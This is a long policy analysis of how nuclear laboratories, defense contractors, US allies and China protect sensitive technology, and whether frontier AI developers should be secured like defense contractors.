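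In 1946 Congress required a background investigation of anyone with access to Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. This ended the reliance on an ally's assurance that someone was trustworthy, but it did not limit what a physicist could learn once cleared.

### The scandal of 1999

In 1999 a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on seven types of US warhead. US intelligence agencies agreed that spying had probably sped up China's weapons program, but they could not tell how much of the program's progress came from spying and how much from public sources or China's own research.

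President Clinton responded by asking former Senator Warren Rudman to lead a 90-day review of the laboratories (Arms Control Association). Rudman's panel wrote that the Energy Department had embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst" (AIP, *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs*, 1999). The panel still considered the computer networks at the five weapons laboratories "riddled with vulnerabilities" (Nextgov, *Report berates DOE lab security*, 1999). Rudman told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that someone could still copy classified files to a disk "and walk out the door."

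Earlier reforms to security at the Department of Energy (DOE) had not lasted. A task force made careful recommendations in December 1990, but a new administration changed the priorities two years later, according to Government Executive's *President's panel blasts DOE 'insolence' on security* (1999). In *Testimony of The Honorable Warren Rudman* (1999), Rudman told a House committee that his panel had wanted to write a report that "would stick."

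The criminal case went badly. Investigators looking for the source of a leak about the W-88 warhead focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. They discovered that he had moved a huge collection of nuclear weapons computer codes to an unsecured network and copied much of it onto tapes, several of which they never found. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but they charged him with 59 other counts in December 1999, and he spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

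The case collapsed after an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and the judge apologized to him for the conditions of his detention. A later Justice Department review criticized the FBI for settling on Lee too early and neglecting other possible sources of the leak. The affair exposed a gap in controls on copying, but the focus on one suspect hurt the search for the spy. Asian American groups urged scientists to boycott the laboratories. The China Initiative revived the same fears nearly two decades later.

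### What the 1999 reforms changed

Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency inside the Energy Department, to run the weapons program with clearer lines of responsibility. In 2014 a congressionally appointed panel concluded that this reform had not produced the effective organization lawmakers intended. The panel blamed an unclear division of authority between the agency and the rest of the department, one of the problems Rudman had wanted to solve.

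Security incidents continued. In 2004 Los Alamos halted most of its work to look for two missing classified disks. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that the inventory was wrong. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. In 2006, police on a drug call found classified Los Alamos documents in a contract worker's home. GAO counted 57 incidents at the laboratory between October 2002 and June 2007 that compromised or may have compromised classified information.

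In a less famous change with a clearer result, Los Alamos cut the number of classified disks and other removable media it had to track from about 87,000 to fewer than 5,000. That left far fewer items to lose or steal, though it doesn't prove that fewer secrets leaked.

Congress also ordered polygraph tests, and the requirement grew to cover as many as 20,000 people. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence in 2002. Their report considered a hypothetical 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, and reducing that number to about 40 would mean missing eight of the ten spies.

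The National Academies concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for screening employees at the nuclear laboratories. In 2006 the Energy Department largely stopped using it as a routine test, but kept it for intelligence work, specific suspicions and some random checks. This is one of the few cases in which the government reduced its use of a counterintelligence tool after outside scientists tested it.

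### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of the US supply of bomb-grade uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the main uranium storehouse, where they painted slogans and splashed blood on the outer wall.

The site had expensive defenses, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that an important camera had not worked for about six months and that guards were used to false alarms. A guard who heard the activists hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work.

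Tests had not revealed how poor security was. The inspector general had reported in 2004 that guards at Y-12 had probably seen the plans for a mock attack beforehand. A few weeks after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found an advance copy of a security exam in a guard's vehicle. The government replaced the guard contractor, repaired equipment and put one company in charge of both the site and its guards. The break-in is evidence of weak protection, although the activists stole nothing.

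### How contractors share warnings

The Defense Department has exchanged threat information with selected contractors since 2007. Companies in the sharing program sign an agreement and report suspicious files or addresses to the department's Cyber Crime Center. Analysts examine the reports, remove the company's name and warn other members. Separately, a standard contract clause requires companies to report certain hacking incidents within 72 hours. AI developers have no general federal duty to report such incidents.

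GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the program had about 1,210 participants in August 2025 and that about 1,600 used similar NSA services. Each program reaches less than 1 percent of the roughly 200,000 companies the department relies on, although some members are large companies that handle much of the sensitive work.

One pilot program provides a useful measure of what the shared information added. In 2011 the NSA gave secret signatures of malicious files to internet providers that filtered traffic for a group of large contractors. A Carnegie Mellon University evaluation, which the Washington Post described in 2012, found that only two of 52 detections of malicious activity came from NSA information that the companies did not already have. The pilot was small and is now 15 years old, and one of those two warnings could have prevented a serious theft. But it suggests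 that government data adds least at companies with good security teams, which include the leading AI developers.

### What thieves took from contractors

About 12,500 facilities hold clearances for classified work. The government struggled to inspect these facilities even though it set the rules. In 2018, GAO reported that the responsible agency was unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016.

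Many of the largest known thefts did not involve breaking into classified systems. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter. They apparently did not get the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. In 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor with around 50 employees. The company had one person running its computers and had not changed default passwords. The Washington Post reported that in early 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a submarine-launched missile, from a US Navy contractor's unclassified network.

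These cases support keeping the most valuable files on separate networks. They also show why a large company's defenses may not protect it if a small supplier has the same files.

### The required controls and the missing audits

Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive government data below the classified level) must follow NIST SP 800-171. The standard has 110 requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login, activity logs and encryption. Contractors have long scored their own compliance, starting with 110 points and subtracting up to five for each missing requirement, so a score can fall below zero.

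Self-scoring has proved unreliable. According to GAO, a 2019 inspector general's report found that companies did not apply the controls consistently. In an extreme case, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104, but an outside consultant later scored it at minus 142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle claims that it had misled the government.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to fix this. It has three levels:

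| Level | Information | Requirements | Original plan for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | Company checks itself every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessor every three years for defense-related data, otherwise the company itself |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors every three years |

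Contracts began requiring self-assessments on November 10, 2025, and outside audits were due to follow a year later. On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, suspended the audits (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Officials also told contracting staff to remove outside-audit requirements from existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026). Companies still have to meet the security requirements, and the government still inspects some of them.

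More than 100,000 companies needed an audit and only about 100 assessment firms could perform one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*. With audits due every three years, each firm would have had to complete more than six a week. GAO had warned in March that officials had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

ISI, a company that sells compliance services, disputes this explanation. Its *CMMC Bottleneck* argues that assessors were using less than 10 percent of their capacity because so few contractors were ready. Both accounts can be true, since there may be too few assessors for the whole industry but enough for the few contractors that were ready.

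Cost estimates also vary widely. GAO reports that the department's estimates for an assessment range from $4,042 to $117,768. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate of up to $593,800 for a small firm's certification. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's summary of news reports, says contractors complained of paying for software, special systems and paperwork as well as assessors. Much of that spending goes to controls that contracts already required, so some of the savings from dropping the audit depend on companies also skipping those controls.

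The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of the responses to a public consultation favored the suspension, and that "Compliance doesn't equal security" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). Davies wants continuous checks instead of a single-day inspection. But Arrington (2026), who used to hold Davies's job, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports on two industry surveys in which contractors had grown more confident than their evidence of compliance justified.

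According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), a task force had outlined changes by late October, but the Defense Department had approved none of them. The delay could affect AI developers directly, because Congress told the department to build its new AI security terms into this certification.

### What can anyone measure?

No public study appears to compare rates of theft at laboratories or contractors before and after a reform. Such a comparison would be hard to make because successful spies avoid detection. If spies steal secrets five times and each theft independently has a 20 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all five go undiscovered is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

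A successful reform can make the record look worse if it also improves detection. Suppose a group of companies suffers ten thefts a year and discovers 20 percent of them, so it reports two. If a reform halves the thefts to five and raises the share discovered to 60 percent, the group reports three.

Officials can track specific weaknesses more reliably than they can count successful thefts. They can count the copies of a secret, as Los Alamos did with its disks, and the people who can reach them. They can record how long an intruder stayed before discovery, and compare a company's own security score with an inspector's. They can also run surprise mock attacks, provided nobody warns the guards.

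### What carries over to AI developers

| | Nuclear laboratories | Defense contractors | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A few government-owned sites | About 200,000 companies | A handful of companies, with data centers in many places |
| Main target | Weapon designs and uranium or plutonium | Design files spread among suppliers | Weights and research methods |
| Pace | Designs last for decades | Products last for years | New models every few weeks or months |
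| Customers | One government | Mainly governments for military products | Businesses and the public |

Frontier developers would be much easier to inspect than defense contractors because there are so few of them. The contractor audits stalled over a shortage of assessors, but the government could send a full-time team to each frontier developer. A leading developer could also easily afford a bill of $593,800. Smaller suppliers that hold a developer's files would be harder to cover, as the F-35 thefts suggest.

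Several practices need little adaptation. Developers can reduce the number of copies of their weights, keep unreleased models on separate networks and report break-ins quickly. They can also limit what each research team knows, but that would slow research more, because researchers learn from one another. Even then, someone in Fuchs's position would still know a great deal.

AI developers would need more frequent inspections than defense contractors get. A developer that releases a model every two months would release 18 between assessments three years apart, and might rebuild its computing clusters in that time. Inspectors would need to check the systems that hold model weights when those systems change, instead of on a fixed schedule.

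Experience guarding nuclear material is a weaker guide to protecting AI models. A nuclear site can detect the loss of a large amount of uranium by measuring its stock, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. A laboratory can also keep its most secret computers off the internet, while a developer with public customers cannot do that for every strong model.

AI developers have an advantage over nuclear laboratories because their secrets lose value faster. A warhead design stolen in the 1980s could still be useful today, but a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. Delaying a theft by 12 months would therefore protect a much larger share of a model's value than of a warhead design's.

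## How do the United Kingdom, other allies and China protect their AI developers?

Most other governments have only a few leading AI developers to protect. US allies rely mainly on advice to companies, backed by legal powers over investors, visitors and people who steal secrets. China also gives advice, but it can stop a private company's engineers from leaving the country.

### Who does what in the United Kingdom

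Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Three public bodies could help them:

- **The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA)** is part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. It advises companies on staff, buildings and the methods foreign spies use.
- **The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)** is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It advises on network defense and helps after serious attacks.
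- **The AI Security Institute** tests advanced models and studies how to reduce their risks. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind but does not guard companies.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publish Secure Innovation, guidance that advises young technology companies to put a board member in charge of security, identify their most valuable assets, limit who can reach those assets, and check investors and partners before sharing anything. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the UK's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, adopted its principles in October 2023 and later issued shared advice. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said at the launch that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

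The guidance is useful to a company with 30 employees and no security team, but it does not explain how to keep out a top intelligence service. DeepMind presumably follows all of it already. A British code on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, is more technical but also voluntary.

Britain does not appear to have created a program in 2025 or 2026 to protect frontier developers from foreign spies. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mostly protect the country from AI. For example, officials will use frontier models to find flaws in government systems and will plan for serious incidents involving AI agents. They are also considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Those reports could cover stolen model weights, but officials have not settled the details.

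Later that month the government assigned £415 million to four security programs, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). They include a £70 million center for finding software vulnerabilities and a £60 million "National Cyber Shield." Developers may benefit from a safer internet, but everyone else will too. MI5 may be privately giving DeepMind much more help.

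### What British law adds

Since January 2022, investors of any nationality have needed the British government's approval before they acquire more than 25 percent of a company that does certain kinds of AI work. A deal made without approval is void. Officials can also examine smaller stakes that give an investor material influence. The Gulf fund in the earlier example, with 2 percent of the shares and an observer at board meetings, would not have to notify the British government, although CFIUS could review the same deal.

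The British law also covers assets such as intellectual property. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The government could presumably also use it to stop a developer from selling its weights or training methods.

The United Kingdom's Academic Technology Approval Scheme screens foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including AI. They need a certificate before they can get a visa, and officials look for links to foreign weapons programs. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries are exempt. The scheme checks people before they arrive, so it would miss a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service recruits later.

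Under the UK's National Security Act 2023, stealing trade secrets for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison. Courts can convict someone who ought to have known they were acting for a foreign power, even if they did not know. This standard might have made it easier to convict someone like Linwei Ding of espionage, although prosecutors would still have needed to prove a link to a foreign state.

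British security clearances also suit AI companies' workforces better than American clearances do, because they usually depend more on how long a person has lived in the country than on citizenship. The standard level that gives regular access to secret material typically requires five years of residence. An Indian researcher who had worked in London for six years might therefore get a clearance that they could not get in San Francisco.

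### Four allies with different methods

**Japan** began issuing clearances for economic security information in May 2025. Ministries can share secrets about infrastructure and supply chains with a company that signs an agreement, once its employees have agreed to background checks. The checks cover foreign ties, criminal history, debts, drug use and mental health, among other things. The employer learns only the result and may not use it for other purposes. Leaking the information is punishable by up to five years in prison. The law covers only information that the government holds, so it helps a developer receive warnings but does not protect the developer's model weights.

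**South Korea** protects company-owned technology through a list of "national core technologies." A company must get approval or notify the government before it transfers a listed technology abroad, and foreign takeovers of companies that own one also face review. Leaking a listed technology abroad carries at least three years in prison, and in July 2025 the maximum fine rose to 6.5 billion won, more than $4 million. A separate law lets companies ask the government for the travel records of key specialists who have consented. The list concentrates on products such as memory chips, displays and batteries, so it protects AI developers' suppliers more than the developers themselves. In 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to a Chinese company.

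Since May 2024, **Canada's** federal research councils have refused to fund work that advances a sensitive technology, including AI, if anyone on the team has current ties to any of about 100 listed institutions in China, Russia and Iran. A researcher can qualify by ending those ties. The rule is based on affiliation rather than nationality, which avoids some of the harm of the China Initiative, but it does not apply to companies that fund their own research.

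**The Netherlands** has proposed screening about 8,000 researchers and master's students a year before they can work with sensitive technology. The government published a draft law for comment in April 2025, but it is unclear whether the law has taken effect.

Some democracies also restrict travel. Taiwan requires people whose work on certain key technologies receives substantial government funding to get approval before they visit mainland China.

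### What does France do for Mistral?

Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European model developer. France can review a non-EU investor that wants control of a French AI company or more than 25 percent of its votes. That review would not normally have applied when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of Mistral in 2025, because ASML was an EU investor and did not gain control. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, also owns shares in Mistral, which gives the government some insight into the company's finances but not necessarily its security.

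France's strongest tool for protecting a private laboratory is the restricted zone. Newcomers need a favorable opinion from a ministry before starting work in one, and entering without permission is a crime. It is not public whether any of Mistral's offices are in such a zone. France's domestic intelligence service also warns companies about foreign spying, and Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which includes limited security commitments.

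France is also a customer of Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. This arrangement protects the military's data and copies of the models, but not necessarily Mistral's research. Mistral publishes the weights of many models for anyone to download, so its unreleased models, methods and staff need the most protection.

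### Reported travel limits in China

China's best-known controls on AI staff do not appear in any published document, and accounts of them rest on unnamed sources. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by US authorities. The next month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

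Bloomberg Law reported in *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) that in May 2026 Chinese officials were requiring top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any foreign trip. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh (2026) in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*.

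Bloomberg reported in September that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) relays the story in *怕都跑去美國？* and adds that the requirement is not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. Officials probably included relatives because an engineer whose children are in Beijing is more likely to return.

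China had long placed similar limits on executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields, so applying them to private developers is plausible. But both 2026 accounts come from Bloomberg, and nobody has published how many people need approval.

### What the published rules say

Article 4 of a Chinese State Council order that took effect on September 15, 2026, allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control, technology-transfer or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits bans on its other grounds to three years but sets no limit for these cases. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation.

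Officials must normally tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could cover many technology cases.

The order does not explain the reported approval requirement. Lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, point out that it creates no general duty to get permission to travel. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, interprets the order more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds even without a breach of export-control rules. The technology clause supports the narrower reading because it requires a violation. However, an exit law in force since 2013 already let State Council departments stop anyone whose departure might endanger national security.

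China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, fits the reports better. People in posts that involve state secrets need approval to go abroad, and the law limits their travel and new jobs for a period after they leave. A US employee with a clearance generally has to report foreign travel but can leave the country. It is unclear whether Chinese officials treat DeepSeek's training methods as state secrets or ask its staff to get approval without relying on any particular law.

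Many ordinary people worried that the September order would affect them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator replied that the order was meant for people involved in illegal cross-border activity.

China also orders companies to grade their computer systems by the harm an attack would cause, register the more sensitive ones with the police and have them tested. The regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo story relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). US agencies accuse both companies of distilling Claude, so the same traffic may worry the US government because of lost technology and the Chinese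 government because of leaked user data.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has also issued warnings on social media since 2023. In them, it describes how foreign spies recruit people and how careless use of AI tools exposes files, and it asks citizens to report suspects. The warnings resemble NPSA's advice but are addressed to the whole population. What the ministry tells developers privately is unknown.

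On November 3, 2026, China's state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, which the country still lacks, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Officials say the law will cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. They do not appear to have published a draft or said whether developers will have to protect their models from foreign spies.

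### How China undid the Manus sale

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. The company started in China and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion and that Manus would close its Chinese operations (Fortune, 2026). China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on January 8, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

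In March, officials reportedly summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them and told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes the story to the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed people. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). Fortune notes that Beijing routinely imposes exit bans during investigations.

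On April 27 the review office of China's planning agency prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The announcement in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) is one sentence long and gives no reasons. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls it the first publicly confirmed use of China's investment review to unwind an international AI deal.

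A foreign investor must notify officials before it takes control of a Chinese company in a sensitive field, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). Control includes a minority stake that gives the investor material influence over management, finance or technology. The review has three stages, which can take a total of 105 working days, about five months, and officials can extend the last one. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that officials ignored the move to Singapore because Manus's technology, founders and data still had close ties to China.

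Meta would have gained Manus's engineers and their knowledge of how to make agents work, but not a Chinese frontier model, because Manus built its agents on other companies' models, including Claude. Blocking the sale protected that knowledge only because the founders could not take jobs at Meta instead. If the reports are right, the travel ban made the block much easier to enforce.

Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, and the founders resumed control on September 1, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reports that the company was competing in China again by October. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* maintains that Chinese AI companies may still expand abroad. However, new rules on overseas investment that took effect in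 July subject them to more supervision when they do, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026).

### What do these controls cost China?

China's travel limits apply to people who have become important, which gives talented young researchers a reason to leave before that happens, as Bloomberg predicts in a story relayed by InternetUA. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without limits, ten of every 100 promising researchers would move abroad at 35, after a decade in Chinese companies. With limits, those ten stay, but 15 others leave at 25. China would keep more secrets, because people who leave at 25 know few of them, but it would lose 15 researchers instead of ten, and for their whole careers. Nobody has published data on whether early departures have risen.

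China may also find it harder to recruit from abroad. A Chinese researcher in California considering a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether taking it would mean needing permission to leave China again. That could make Chinese companies less attractive just as visa trouble and suspicion push some researchers out of the United States. Founders who live abroad may also refuse an invitation to Beijing after what reportedly happened to Xiao and Ji. In October 2025, China introduced a visa that lets young foreign science and technology graduates come without a job offer, but CISTEC notes that Chinese law can also stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case.

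DeepSeek may be less exposed than this suggests. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A company that trains its researchers at home depends less on returning emigrants, though it may still miss what emigrants learn abroad.

Chinese developers still publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so the travel limits mainly protect training methods, unreleased models and plans. Engineers who cannot attend a foreign conference can still publish papers or speak by video, but they miss the private conversations in which researchers trade unpublished ideas. A spy would start with those same conversations, so keeping engineers out of them also protects secrets.

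There is no sign yet that the controls have slowed China down. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This is weak evidence that the controls are harmless, because most of them are less than a year old, and distillation or better chips could hide a loss of talent. The benefits are just as hard to measure, since no public case shows that a travel limit stopped a leak. Foreign intelligence services can also still approach engineers online.

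Since the Manus case, investors in Chinese AI startups also can no longer count on a sale to a large US company, which was one of their main ways to profit. Some will offer founders less money or ask them to start the company outside China.

### The countries compared

| Country | Advice or command | Main focus | Treatment of foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly advice, with orders on exports and classified work | Networks, chips and ownership | Citizens only for ordinary clearances, licenses for some controlled technology |
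| United Kingdom | Mostly advice, with orders on large investments | People, networks and ownership | Screening before some research, clearances possible after enough years in the country |
| Japan | Companies choose whether to receive secrets, then must follow the rules | People who see government information | Background checks cover foreign ties |
| South Korea | Orders for listed technologies | Transfers abroad and ownership | Rules concentrate on where technology goes |
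| Canada | Conditions on research grants | Ties to listed institutions | Depends on current affiliation, not nationality |
| France | Advice, with orders on investment and restricted zones | Sites and ownership | Ministry vets newcomers to restricted zones |
| China | Orders, with public warnings | People, networks and ownership | Reported travel approvals apply to Chinese staff, while a new visa invites young foreigners |

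## Should frontier AI developers be secured like defense contractors?

Chinese officials can give orders to private AI developers, while US agencies mostly make offers that developers can refuse. Some Americans want their government to secure AI companies the way it secures defense contractors, but they disagree about the arrangements. Each row of this table adds to the one above it.

| Version | What the government does | What the company still controls |
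|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards and inspections | Sets minimum defenses, sends inspectors, punishes failures | Staff, sites and research |
| Vetted staff and cleared sites | Checks people who can reach weights or key methods, approves buildings | Research plans and products |
| Government guards and networks | Protects data centers, runs or monitors the networks inside | Research and products, within limits |
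| State-run project | Directs the research and decides who may use the models | Perhaps ownership and later civilian sales |

Copying the contractor rules word for word would achieve little, because they protect the government's information, not a company's own secrets. Supporters of contractor-style security want new rules that cover model weights and research methods. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat securing AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision, a principle consistent with every row of the table.

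Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went furthest in two chapters of *Situational Awareness* (2024), *Lock Down the Labs* and *The Project*. He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, and compared the result to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. However, he also expected the leading developers to merge, whereas the Pentagon buys aircraft from Boeing without merging it with its competitors. The US government had announced no such project by early December 2026.

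### The argument for state protection

The case for going beyond voluntary help rests on four premises:

1. The strongest models, or the methods behind them, will be strategically decisive.
2. Foreign states can steal them.
3. Companies cannot stop a determined state by themselves.
4. Government methods can.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights supports the claims about theft and the limits of private security, but it addresses its main recommendations to developers and does not call for a state project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, examines how a national project might work. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including former state hackers and staff at leading developers. It reports severe security weaknesses and warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

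### Would a stolen model be decisive?

Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have done little for China. He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research itself, because a country that was far behind could run many copies of it and catch up quickly.

That kind of model may be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied partly on an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published in a hurry. The premise is therefore plausible, but it is a forecast about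 models that do not exist yet. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model.

The value of a theft also depends on how soon the thief could have built something similar. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published its method. In 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third on a leading index, behind two American systems.

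Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is known to have stolen weights, but their models are not clear examples of independent invention. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, a practice called distillation, and US agencies say Moonshot did the same with Claude's. Clearances and armed guards would not stop distillation, because distillers send requests through the same service as paying customers.

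*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, considers which hard step in AI development the United States could stop China from reproducing. It rules out the software that helps a model plan and use tools, because a few engineers at the author's startup built a good version in months. Advanced chips are much harder to reproduce, but export controls protect that advantage more directly than secrecy at AI companies does.

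Aschenbrenner cites a historical case in which secrecy worked. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly, and Germany's project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much this mattered, because the cost of pure graphite also deterred the Germans. A single secret can clearly help when a rival is stuck on the problem it solves. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens in AI, because they notice when a rival catches up but never hear of methods that stayed secret.

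### Can companies keep states out?

There is good evidence that a state could get into a developer's systems. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code and left a harmless proposed change as proof. An intelligence service has far more people and time than a startup. The break-in did not reach any model weights, so it is stronger evidence of the risk to code and research methods than of the risk to weights.

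The claim that companies cannot protect themselves from state attackers without government help has weaker support. In 2024, Aschenbrenner cited one unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the model weights if stealing them were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could cut the risk below 10 percent. RAND researchers have since argued that companies could now build a facility that would resist top state attackers, though it could only run finished models, not train new ones.

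Aschenbrenner also cites trading firms as an example of good private security, since they protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. These firms mostly face competitors, not foreign intelligence services, but the example suggests that AI companies could do much more without help. Some companies have begun to do more. Constantin reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

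Government methods have failed too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful state hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and both the nuclear laboratories and defense contractors have lost important secrets. But the premise requires only that government methods reduce the risk much further than companies could alone. This is most believable for vetting and for intelligence on foreign spies. There is much less reason to think an agency would run a developer's computer network better than the developer does.

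### Would security cost more than it saves?

Strict security slows research. Engineers wait for approvals, teams cannot discuss their work freely, and many foreign researchers may lose access or leave. Aschenbrenner replies that the United States is better off working at 90 percent speed and keeping its results than working at full speed and losing everything. Each developer resists a slowdown that its competitors would not share, so he wants every developer to accept the same burden. He adds that imposing strict security suddenly in a crisis would be more disruptive than building it up now.

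His comparison assumes that spies would otherwise steal everything. A fairer test is how likely theft must be before the benefits of security outweigh the slower research. Suppose the United States leads China by L months and a major theft would cut that lead to one month. Without strict security, if the chance of theft in a year is p, the average lead is L(1 − p) + p. If strict security slows research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and lowers the chance of theft to 5 percent, the average lead becomes 0.95(L − 1.2) + 0.05.

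| Lead without theft | Security preserves more of the lead if the yearly chance of theft would otherwise exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 62 percent |
| 8 months | 21 percent |
| 24 months | 10 percent |

Critics who think the lead is short therefore have a serious point. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With an 8-month lead, the answer depends on whether the risk of theft is above or below about one in five, and nobody can measure that risk. The calculation also assumes that a thief would only catch up. If a stolen model could automate research, the thief might pull ahead, and security would be worth much more.

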